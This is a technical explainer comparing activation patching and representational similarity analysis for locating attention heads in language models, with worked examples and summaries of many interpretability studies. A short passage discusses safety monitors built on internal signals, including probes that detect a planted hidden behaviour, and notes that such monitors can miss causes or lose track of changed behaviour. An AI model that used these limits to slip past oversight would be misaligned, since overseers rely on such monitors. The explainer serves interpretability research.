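# Locating model components by causal effect or by encoded structure: activation patching and representational similarity analysis compared

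## Attention heads and the two questions asked about them

Activation patching and representational similarity analysis (RSA) are two methods for finding the parts of a language model that matter for a task. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an internal value in one run of the model with the corresponding value from another run and measures how the output changes. In RSA, the researcher compares a component's activity across many prompts to see whether those that share a concept produce similar activity. Both methods can rank the attention heads in a model, which are small units that move information from one part of a text to another and number in the hundreds or thousands in a large model.

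The two rankings can disagree almost completely. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) applied both methods to four models from the Llama and Qwen families, using simple word relations such as "opposite of". The heads that most changed the answer were largely different from the heads that most cleanly encoded the relation, though they lay at similar depths. The models contained a representation of "opposite" that was fairly stable across languages and question types, but their answers did not depend chiefly on the heads that carried it.

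### What a head adds to the model

The models in question are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. It revises these vectors layer by layer. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a small feed-forward network) processes each token's vector on its own. Neither overwrites the vector. Each adds to it:

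hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + MLPₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ

Here hₗ is a token's vector after layer l, MLPₗ is what the MLP in that layer adds, and aₗⱼ is what head j adds. At any depth, the token's vector is its starting vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Those who study heads mostly look at the last token of the prompt, because the model computes its next word from the stream at that position.

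An attention head assigns a weight to each token up to the current one, takes a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the heads in a layer work in parallel and that each adds a separate term to the layer's attention output. Researchers can therefore experiment on one head at a time, changing its term without changing the others in that layer.

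A later component multiplies the stream by its own input matrix, and any direction that the matrix sends to zero has no effect on the component. Suppose the stream held only three numbers. One head adds (2, 0, 0), a second adds (0, 5, 0), and a later head's input matrix picks out the first number. The later head receives 2 regardless of what the second head adds in the second position. Real heads often work in 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands, so each of a head's input matrices must discard most directions. MLPs are less restricted because their input matrices usually have more rows than the stream has dimensions, though their weights may still give some directions very little influence.

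Information also stays in the residual stream until some layer actively cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. A head can therefore write clearly encoded information that no later component uses, and a researcher who inspects the stream afterwards will still find it.

### A prompt to experiment on

Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?", a capable model continues with "dirty". It picks up the task from the examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. This ability is called in-context learning.

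The concept in this prompt is the antonym relation. The format is the way the prompt presents it, here an open-ended question in English. The same concept could appear in French ("chaud → froid, grand → petit, propre → ?") or as a multiple-choice question with the options "(a) dirty" and "(b) late". The correct continuation then changes from "dirty" to "sale" or "a". A component that makes the word "dirty" more probable helps only with the original prompt. A component that encodes the antonym relation could give the same output in all three formats, which researchers call invariance.

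Researchers have several ways besides patching and RSA to examine a component on prompts like these. One is ablation, which removes the component's contribution, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts. If the model then does worse at the task, its performance depended on that contribution.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs. If the output shifts as intended, the vector can influence the answer.

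A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as its language, from the model's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it.

### Effect and encoding

The causal question about an attention head is whether changing its output changes the model's answer. The encoding question is whether its outputs group prompts by concept. Patching and ablation address the causal question, and representational similarity analysis (RSA) addresses the encoding question. Probes address a related question, which is whether a classifier can detect the concept in the head's outputs. A classifier can do this even when the concept hardly affects how similar the outputs are overall.

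It is easy to imagine heads for which the answers differ. Take a head that favours English words whenever the examples are in English. Replacing its output could cost the model the answer "dirty", yet its outputs would sort prompts by language, with antonyms and synonyms in the same pile. Now take a head that writes one fixed vector for every antonym prompt, in directions to which no later component responds. It would group prompts by concept perfectly, and replacing its output would do nothing. (A null result can also mean that other heads supply the same information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, warn that unchanged performance after a removal does not show that the information was unused.)

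### Function vectors and induction heads

Much of the evidence on these questions concerns function vectors, which Todd, Li and colleagues introduced in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). In a crude first test, they averaged the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added that average to the stream while GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, processed a single word with no examples. At layer 12, this made the model produce the antonym 24.3% of the time.

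To get a stronger vector, they turned to individual heads. They used activation patching to rank GPT-J's 448 heads by their average effect on the correct answer and kept the top ten. For each task, they averaged each of these heads' outputs over many prompts, then summed the ten averages to get the task's function vector. Adding this vector raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% across six tasks. For the much larger Llama 2 70B, a vector from 100 of its own heads raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only the questions that a model answers correctly when given ten examples.

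Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, reached a similar result with a different method. They ran the model on a prompt with examples and an irrelevant query, and took the whole residual stream at one intermediate layer, without selecting heads. They then inserted this "task vector" into a run with only the real query. The model kept about 80–90% of its usual accuracy, compared with 10–20% with neither examples nor vector. When the prompt showed one task and the vector came from another, the model mostly performed the vector's task.

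The heads that produce function vectors are distinct from induction heads, an earlier candidate for the mechanism of in-context learning. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies it. At the last arrow of "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", such a head would attend to "cold" and "small", which followed the earlier arrows, and make the model more likely to repeat one of them. Copying alone cannot produce "dirty", because that word is not in the prompt. The heads that Todd and colleagues selected also attend mainly to the example answers, so where a head attends is not enough to identify which kind it is.

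Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of up to seven billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by each measure had no overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. Ablating function-vector heads clearly reduced accuracy on tasks given by example. Ablating induction heads also reduced it somewhat, but most of that loss disappeared when Yin and Steinhardt spared the heads that also ranked among the top function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, the remaining loss was about the same as from ablating random heads.

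The two kinds are related, though. Function-vector heads typically scored around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction measure, and in models with saved training checkpoints, many of them had started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that earlier researchers credited induction heads with effects that came from heads that scored high on both measures. When heads with different functions have correlated scores, an experiment that ignores the correlation can attribute an effect to the wrong heads.

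### Why one answer has stood in for the other

Todd and colleagues looked for states with a causal effect and said explicitly that they wanted more than correlation. Yet from the 24.3% result they concluded that the averaged state "does encode the antonym task". This is a natural inference, because if adding a vector makes a model produce opposites, the vector presumably has something to do with oppositeness. The vector also worked in contexts quite unlike its source. Inserting it into an ordinary sentence that asked what a word means raised GPT-J's rate of producing the opposite from 1.5% to 55.2%. *Causality ≠ Invariance* cites this portability as the reason researchers have often treated function vectors as encodings of the underlying concept. For example, *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes an antonym task vector as encoding "the abstract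 notion" of finding the antonym.

Sometimes the two answers coincide, which makes the habit harder to notice. The task vectors of Hendel and colleagues controlled the output and also formed a separate cluster for each task. But the clustering test varied only the examples and the dummy query, not the format, so it could not distinguish a vector for "antonym" from one for "antonym, written with arrows". Telling them apart requires presenting the same concept in several formats.

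The confusion extends beyond function vectors. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a study of image models that count objects, Huang and Chang (2025) write that the information recoverable from a state and that state's influence on the output are "often conflated". The opposite error also occurs, when a successful probe is taken as proof that the model uses the information the probe found.

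### What depends on the distinction

Barez and colleagues call localisation a standard first step for steering, probing and editing models. People choose a component based on one kind of evidence and then use it for a purpose that may need another kind.

Someone who builds a steering vector from high-effect heads using English open-ended prompts has good reason to expect it to work on prompts of that kind. Whether it also works in French depends on how much those heads represent the concept independently of the prompt format, which patching in a single format does not test.

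A monitor attached to a head that encodes a concept may correctly detect the concept even when the model answers wrongly. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson raise this possibility in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025). For some purposes, the monitored signal doesn't need to cause the behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe probes that almost perfectly distinguished triggered from ordinary inputs in a model with a planted hidden behaviour. An alarm of this kind works as long as the signal reliably accompanies the behaviour, but the behaviour could change without the signal changing.

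A monitor can also miss a cause. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) steered six models on 12 tasks and compared the results with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to its intermediate layers. Its steering vectors are differences between average streams with and without examples, not sums of selected heads. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the lens could not recover the right answer at any layer. In the Llama and Gemma models, the lens readings barely changed on such tasks even after successful steering, so a monitor that relied on them would have detected almost nothing.

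*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known warning about using activation patching to guide model editing. It examined causal tracing, a form of activation patching that researchers had used to decide where a model stores a fact and so where to change it. Causal tracing measures an effect on the probability of the right answer, but its users read the result as an estimate of how much information a layer holds. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then tried to overwrite each one at different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised that only to 94.8%. Edits at layer 6, the editing method's default, succeeded almost every time, even for facts that tracing had placed elsewhere. The study covered facts and MLP layers rather than word relations and attention heads,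 but it exposed the same mistake of inferring where a model keeps information from a measured effect.

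## How activation patching measures a head's causal effect

Causal tracing scores a layer by the difference between two runs of the model. Researchers rank attention heads by the average indirect effect (AIE), which is also a difference between runs. The meaning of a head's AIE depends on how they set up those runs.

### From stored outputs to a score

Todd and colleagues compute the AIE from two kinds of prompt. A clean prompt pairs each example input with its correct answer, as in "hot → cold, big → small, clean →". A corrupted prompt shuffles the example answers, as in "hot → small, big → cold, clean →", so that no rule links inputs to answers.

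They first run the model on many clean prompts for a task t, keeping only those on which it ranks the right answer first. They average each head's output at the last token:

āₗⱼᵗ = average of aₗⱼ(p) over the clean prompts p for task t

Next they run a corrupted prompt p̃ and record the probability that the model gives to the correct answer y, written f(p̃)[y]. Then they run the same prompt again, overwriting one head's output with its stored average and letting every later layer recompute. The change in probability is that head's causal indirect effect (CIE) on that prompt:

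CIE(aₗⱼ | p̃) = f(p̃ | aₗⱼ := āₗⱼᵗ)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

The AIE averages this over the corrupted prompts P̃ₜ of each task, and then over the set T of tasks:

AIE(aₗⱼ) = (1/|T|) Σₜ (1/|P̃ₜ|) Σ_p̃ CIE(aₗⱼ | p̃)

The table works through one head with invented numbers, for two tasks and two corrupted prompts per task.

| Task and query | Probability of the answer, corrupted run | Same, with the head's clean average | CIE |
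|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, "clean → dirty" | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Antonyms, "wet → dry" | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Plurals, "cat → cats" | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Plurals, "box → boxes" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The head averages 0.20 on antonyms and 0.02 on plurals, so its AIE is 0.11. A head that added 0.11 on every prompt would have the same AIE, even though it wouldn't specialize in antonyms as the first head does.

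This is still the usual procedure. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) follows it, including the shuffled answers. Todd and colleagues had used only open-ended English prompts. Opiełka and colleagues averaged over all 21 of their combinations of concept and format, but otherwise followed the same procedure. In their models, most heads scored close to zero, and only a few had a measurable effect.

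### Corruption, metric and position

Shuffling the answers leaves some clues to the task, because the answer words alone can suggest it. On shuffled prompts, GPT-J still got 39.1% of queries right and Llama 2 70B got 52.3%, counting only queries that each model answers correctly from ten unshuffled examples. A patch can restore only the information that the corruption removed, so a head's measured effect largely leaves out any surviving clues it carries.

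The measured effect also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two methods in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. One adds random noise to the vectors of the key words, as causal tracing originally did. The other swaps in a similar word, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". When they patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps.

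Zhang and Nanda also tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Patching identified different heads depending on whether the prompt was corrupted with noise or by swapping words. With noise, one head appeared to hurt the answer, although earlier work had found that it helps by signalling that a name has occurred twice. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into abnormal states, and they recommend word swaps.

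The choice of metric also affects a head's score. A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next word and converts the logits into probabilities. Adding 2 to one word's logit can raise its probability from 0.1% to 0.7%, or from 27% to 73%. If the AIE is based on probabilities, a head that changes a logit by the same amount on different prompts can therefore get very different scores on them.

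Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. This is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. Components contribute to it roughly additively, and a head that raises both logits equally does not affect it. But a patch that merely damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and so look helpful.

Probability can also miss heads that work against the right answer, because the answer's probability in a corrupted run may already be too low to fall much. GPT-2 small has two well-known heads of this kind in the name task. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by swapping words, and detected both heads with the logit difference but only one with probability.

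Todd and colleagues patch only at the last token, which also limits the search. The head that signals a repeated name acts at the name's second occurrence, so a patch at the last token would not change that output. A head with a low AIE may therefore still be essential earlier in the prompt.

### What restores the answer and what the answer needs

Activation patching can test whether clean activations are enough to restore the answer, by putting them into a corrupted run (denoising), or whether the model needs them, by putting corrupted activations into a clean run (noising). Heimersheim and Nanda, who use these terms, stress that the two tests are not symmetric.

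Suppose the model gives the right answer only if heads A and B both supply the right signal. Restoring just one of them in a corrupted run then changes nothing, because the other is still wrong. If instead either head is enough, corrupting only A in a clean run changes nothing, because B still supplies the signal.

| How the heads combine | Clean output of A put into a corrupted run | Corrupted output of A put into a clean run |
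|---|---|---|
| A AND B | No change, so the test misses A | The model loses the answer |
| A OR B | The answer returns | No change, so the test misses A |

The AIE works only from clean to corrupted, so it misses the AND case. Something close to that case occurs in GPT-2's name task. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, looked for the heads that carry the order of the two names. In the layer where this information emerges, they trained an intervention on each head separately, and none of these interventions ever switched the name as intended. Intervening on the two most important heads together switched it in less than 20% of cases, and intervening on the layer's whole attention output switched it in about 48%.

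Patching heads in pairs would catch some such cases, but GPT-J's 448 heads already make about 100,000 pairs.

The OR case is a problem mainly for ablation and corrupted-to-clean patching. When researchers ablate a GPT-2 head that copies the correct name, a backup head that had contributed little replaces part of the lost effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups replace about 70% of it. Ablation therefore still shows some effect for the original head, but much less than the head normally contributes.

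A head with a high AIE may compute the antonym relation itself or may only pass it on. A late head's stored output comes from a clean run, so it already includes the results of the earlier components that feed it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", but restoring the head alone does not, so this test attributes the whole effect to the neuron even though it depends on the head.

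### An effect belongs to a contrast

Patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts. For example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds components that deal with the language. A component that registers only that the answer is a place would show up in neither experiment. A claim that a head is causal is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the contrast between the prompts. To study an abstract variable, researchers build pairs of prompts that differ in it.

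For the AIE, the clean and corrupted prompts have the same format and language, but differ in whether the examples follow a rule. A head that encodes only "open-ended question in English" would have the same output in both runs and score zero. A head whose output blends the antonym relation with that format could score very high, because the corrupted prompt lacks the relation but already has the right format. A head's AIE is not reduced because it also encodes format. Even when Opiełka and colleagues patched outputs from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones, the same heads had the highest scores.

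A component with a large effect on one task may not be specific to that task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected the heads and MLPs with the highest estimated effects on each of six tasks, in five models. With one method of estimating effects, removing a task's own components lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's components. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. Most of the shared components were MLPs, so the results are weaker evidence about heads.

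### Estimating the effect from gradients

Full patching is slow. Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 heads, so testing each one on 200 prompts takes more than a million runs. Attribution patching replaces them with an estimate. If M is the measured output, such as the correct answer's probability, then

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∇M

The gradient ∇M is the rate at which M changes with the head's output, measured at the corrupted run. One backward pass computes this gradient for every head.

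The estimate treats the response as a straight line. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the answer has a probability of 1% in the corrupted run and that the head's clean output would add 4 to its logit. The slope at the starting point predicts a gain of about 4 percentage points, but the true gain is about 35.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the nonlinear response of the rest of the network rather than to the component itself. The leading error is ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. They divide the size of this term by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. The estimate is usually safe when the score is near zero, but the error may be as large as the estimate when the score is near one. Calculating the correction takes one additional backward pass,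 and a version that takes five smaller steps cut the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant check for ranking heads by AIE. It compares attribution patching with full patching on the same trials in Llama-3.1-70B, using a task in which the model completes abstract patterns. The effect sizes correlated at r = .983, and the two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads, 90% of the top 50 and 91% of the top 150. But the complete rankings correlated at only ρ = .60.

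These figures are consistent if most heads have effects near zero, as in the word-relation models. A few large effects would then dominate r, while ρ would give equal weight to the order of thousands of heads that barely differ. Attribution patching is accurate enough here to pick the top heads, but it provides weaker support for a study that correlates the complete AIE ranking with another score. Pinier and colleagues used attribution patching in 16 more models and caution that one validation does not establish its accuracy in the others.

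*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compared attribution patching with full patching in two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The attribution patching estimates correlated strongly with the full patching results in GR00T N1.7 (r = .946) but hardly at all in π0.5 (r = .089). When the instructions in π0.5 swapped "left" and "right", attribution patching estimated near-zero effects for several layers where full patching found strongly negative ones. The study patched whole layers in a robot controller, not heads in a language model, but it shows that the approximation can fail completely.

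Refined versions of the shortcut can also disagree. Li and Subramani used two of them to score the same components on the same examples, and the scores correlated at only ρ = .36. There was less overlap between the components the two methods selected for a single task than between the components one of the methods selected for two different tasks.

### The dormant-pathway objection

The patches described so far replace a head's whole output, but researchers can also replace only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains that direction so that the patch changes the answer as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a patch can succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use.

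Their toy network copies a number x to its output through three hidden units. Units 1 and 3 always hold x, and unit 2 always holds 0. The output is

0 × (unit 1) + 2 × (unit 2) + 1 × (unit 3) = x

Only unit 3 does any work. Unit 1 varies, but the output ignores it. Unit 2 could affect the output, but it never varies.

On x = 1, the network's hidden state is (1, 0, 1). We patch in the state for x = 5, which is (5, 0, 5), along the direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally. The difference between the states is (4, 0, 4), and its part along that direction is (2, 2, 0). The patched state is therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the correct output for x = 5, but the patch produces it by activating unit 2, which is otherwise always zero. To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of the direction that later weights ignore and patch again. If the effect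 vanishes, they treat the original result as an illusion.

Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject that word. They argue that a network's activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction may well contain such a part. They apply the test to unit 3, which the network actually uses. Patching unit 3 moves the output from 1 to 5, but patching the stripped-down direction moves it only to 1.8, so unit 3 wrongly fails the test. The 1.8 depends on leaving the stripped direction at its reduced length. At full length it moves the output to 5, but so does the stripped version of the suspect direction. In this network, the test cannot distinguish the good direction from the bad one at either length.

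They also found that the evidence from real models was weak. In GPT-2's name task, the directions that Makelov and colleagues trained in MLP layers produced the intended switch in at most 4.2% of cases. For facts, Makelov and colleagues tested each direction on the same single pair of facts they had fitted it to.

The toy network still proves that a patch can succeed without using the network's normal route. Wu and colleagues would count such a case in a real model as a discovery about the model's latent structure. That is reasonable when studying what the model can be made to do, but not when explaining what produced its answer in an ordinary run.

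In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a more practical check, which compares the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. The effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the answer in the opposite direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on movie reviews, a direction trained in the standard way moved the answer three times as far as the whole state did at the last step before the output. Changing only the training objective, so that it aimed for the network's own effect, removed most of the excess across the models they tested. This comparison would not reveal the problem in the toy network, because the suspect direction and the whole state both give 5 there.

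The AIE largely escapes the problem of learned directions, since it replaces a head's entire output and trains nothing.

### States the model never produces by itself

Patching a whole head can still create an unnatural state, because most of the residual stream comes from the corrupted prompt while the head's output is an average over clean prompts. The model may never produce that combination by itself. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that some researchers raise the same objection to overwriting activations with zeros or dataset averages, and prefer to insert an activation from another real prompt.

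Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* how easily an intervention can move activations outside their natural range. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They also measured three common kinds of intervention in trained models, and all three pushed activations away from the natural distribution.

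Whether an unnatural state matters depends on how later layers use it. If the unnatural part lies in directions that those layers ignore, it cannot affect the answer. But Grant and colleagues built a small circuit in which it does affect the answer. Two hidden units normally signal class A, and a third is silent for every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B input makes the circuit answer "A", as a researcher would hope, but the whole signal comes from the third unit. The experiment therefore seems to confirm a mechanism that the circuit never uses. An unnatural state can also leave the answer unchanged in one context and flip it in another.

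As a partial remedy, they added a training penalty that keeps patched states close to natural ones. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the intervention less accurate. They do not claim that the penalty removes every hidden pathway, and they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence. They also don't think that divergence alone invalidates a result.

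Researchers can also use ordinary controls. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, new families of prompts and patches from unrelated states. For example, if a head seems to carry the antonym relation, researchers could patch in its average output from prompts about plurals instead. If this made "dirty" just as likely as the antonym patch did, the head's effect could not be due to the antonym relation.

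## How representational similarity analysis measures what a head encodes

Researchers compute an RSA score from ordinary runs of the model, without using its answers. Activation patching requires them to intervene on a head and observe the model's answer.

### A method from neuroscience

*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced the method to compare brain scans, single-cell recordings and computer models. These are hard to compare directly, because a point in a scan does not correspond to any particular unit in a model. Researchers instead compare patterns of similarity. They show the same pictures to a person, a monkey and a model, and calculate for each how much the activity differs between every pair of pictures. Each set of differences forms a square table with one row and one column per picture. Because all three tables have the same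 rows and columns, researchers can correlate them.

One of the tables can also come from a hypothesis. *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models* (Kriegeskorte, 2009) gives the example of a categorical model, which predicts similar activity within a category and dissimilar activity between categories. Studies of attention heads use this kind of model, with prompts instead of pictures and concepts as the categories.

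### The concept score

Opiełka and colleagues score each head in four steps. They run the model on N prompts and record the head's output vᵢ at the last token of each prompt i. They then calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs:

Sᵢⱼ = (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (|vᵢ| |vⱼ|)

This is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores their lengths. Next comes the hypothesis, in the form of a binary design matrix:

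Dᵢⱼ = 1 if prompts i and j share a concept, and 0 otherwise

The concept score is the rank correlation between the two:

concept score = Spearman's ρ between the entries of S and D below the diagonal

Both matrices are symmetric, so the lower triangle contains each pair once. Spearman's ρ ranks the values in each triangle, gives tied values their average rank, and correlates the two sets of ranks. A high score means prompts with the same concept tend to have the most similar outputs.

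With seven concepts, three formats and 50 prompts for each combination, Opiełka and colleagues had 1,050 prompts and 550,725 pairs. About 14% of those pairs share a concept. The score cannot reach 1, because D has only two values while S has many. If a proportion p of the pairs share the attribute and no similarities are tied, the highest possible score is √(3p(1 − p)). For the concept matrix this is about 0.60. For a matrix that marks whether two prompts are both open-ended or both multiple-choice, p is about 56% and the highest possible score is 0.86. A score of 0.5 is therefore close to the maximum for concept but not for question type. This limit does not affect comparisons between heads on the same matrix.

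A head can have a positive concept score without being invariant to format, because about a third of the same-concept pairs also share a format. Suppose a head gave similar outputs for antonym prompts in English and similar outputs for antonym prompts in French, but the English outputs were unrelated to the French ones. If it treated every concept and format this way, and its other similarities were random, it would score about 0.20. Counting only pairs from different formats would remove this contribution.

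### The design matrix sets the question

Researchers can test the same recorded outputs for different properties by changing D. If D marks pairs of prompts in the same language, the score measures how strongly a head's outputs group by language. Pinier and colleagues used 1,200 pattern-completion prompts that varied in pattern, alphabet and response format. They compute their concept score with a matrix that marks pairs sharing a pattern, and use a matrix that marks pairs sharing an alphabet as a control.

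RSA can distinguish between two explanations of what a head encodes only if their matrices differ. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka and colleagues built separate matrices for question type, response type (word or letter) and whether the answer appeared in the prompt. In their antonym, category and translation tasks, every multiple-choice prompt required a letter and included the answer, while every open-ended prompt required a word and did not include the answer. The three matrices are therefore identical on these prompts, and RSA cannot determine which property a head responds to. The matrices do differ on their other tasks, which are about what comes before or after an item in a sequence.

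Careful studies check for this problem before interpreting the scores. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) tests whether heads distinguish a copy of a list from an alias, which is a second name for the same list. Across the 144 prompts, the copy/alias matrix was almost uncorrelated with the matrices for the position of the queried item (r ≈ −0.01) and the position of the answer (r = 0.086), so a head that tracked only one of these positions would be unlikely to appear to distinguish copies from aliases.

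Another precaution is to hold the words fixed. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) presents two entities, each paired with an attribute, and then asks about one of them. Each problem has two versions with the pairs in opposite orders, so the queried word stays the same but moves from one pair position to the other. A head that encodes the word should give similar outputs for both versions, while the outputs of a head that encodes the pair's position should form two groups, one per position. The outputs of the heads that retrieve the position formed two clear groups. The outputs of the heads that retrieve the answer also grouped by position, but showed some similarity between the two versions of a problem.

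RSA can still be informative when attributes are correlated. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on data in which shape and texture were correlated. RSA remained most sensitive to the feature the network had learned to output, even when the correlation was fairly strong.

*Representational structure or task structure?* (Cai, Schuck and colleagues, 2019) showed that the usual way of estimating brain activity from noisy scans creates similarities that are not in the brain. Researchers can read a head's output exactly, so they do not need to estimate it.

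### Two heads whose rankings reverse

A small example shows how the concept score and the causal effect can come apart. Take four prompts that combine a concept c (+1 for antonyms, −1 for synonyms) with a format f (+1 for open-ended, −1 for multiple-choice). Two heads each write two numbers:

Head 1 outputs (3c, f)
Head 2 outputs (c, 3f)

Both encode the concept and the format, but the concept accounts for 90% of the variation in head 1 and 10% in head 2. On the open-ended antonym prompt, head 1 outputs (3, 1), and on the multiple-choice antonym prompt it outputs (3, −1). Their dot product is 9 − 1 = 8 and both vectors have a squared length of 10, so their cosine similarity is 0.8. The six pairs give:

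| Pairs of prompts | Entry in concept matrix | Cosine, head 1 | Cosine, head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept, different format (2 pairs) | 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Different concept, same format (2 pairs) | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both different (2 pairs) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

In the order of the table, head 1's similarities have ranks 5.5, 3.5 and 1.5, each occurring twice. The entries of the concept matrix have ranks 5.5, 2.5 and 2.5. Subtracting the mean rank of 3.5 leaves 2, 0 and −2 for the head, and 2, −1 and −1 for the matrix. Head 1's concept score is therefore

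ρ = 2 × (4 + 0 + 2) / √(16 × 12) = 12 / 13.86 ≈ 0.87

For head 2, the first two deviations change places, so the numerator becomes 2 × (0 − 2 + 2) = 0 and the concept score is 0. With a same-format matrix, the two heads' scores would swap.

Suppose that later layers don't use head 1's output. They multiply the first number from head 2 by 2 and add the result to the logit of the right answer on an antonym prompt, where there is one wrong alternative. In a corrupted run, the examples follow no rule, so the first number from each head is 0 and each answer has a probability of 50%. Restoring head 2's clean output changes its first number to 1, which raises the logit difference to 2 and the probability of the right answer to 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. Restoring head 1's clean output changes its first number to 3 but has no effect on the answer. Head 2 therefore ranks first by causal effect, although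 head 1 ranks first by concept score.

A head's concept score and its causal effect can change independently. If later layers multiplied head 2's first number by 4, patching would raise the right answer to 98%, while the head's concept score would stay at 0. If head 2 wrote 0.3f instead of 3f, its concept score would rise to 0.87, while its effect on the answer would stay the same. The concept score depends on how large the concept is compared with everything else in the head's output. The causal effect depends on which parts of the output later components use and how strongly they weight them. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the similarity table as showing which distinctions a representation emphasises, but later layers can also use distinctions that the representation does not emphasise.

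With only four prompts, the score changes unusually abruptly. Because ρ uses only ranks, a head that wrote (1.1c, f) would also score 0.87, while one that wrote (c, f) would score 0.5. With many prompts and other sources of variation, the score would change more gradually as the concept's share grew.

### Probes and CKA on the same two heads

A linear probe could identify the concept perfectly from either head by checking whether the first number is positive. If each number had random noise with a standard deviation of 1, this probe would be right 99.9% of the time for head 1 and 84% for head 2. The format reduced head 2's concept score to zero, but it would not affect the probe, because the format is encoded in a different direction from the concept.

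Kriegeskorte also notes that pattern classifiers can detect even small amounts of information about a category. He recommends RSA partly because it does not require researchers to define categories in advance. A binary design matrix removes much of that advantage because it defines the categories in advance, as a probe's labels do.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is closer to RSA. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, define its linear version as

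CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

Here X and Y have one row per prompt, and each column has mean zero. XXᵀ contains the dot product of each pair of rows, the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Like RSA, CKA therefore compares tables of similarities, but it keeps the lengths of the vectors and does not convert values to ranks.

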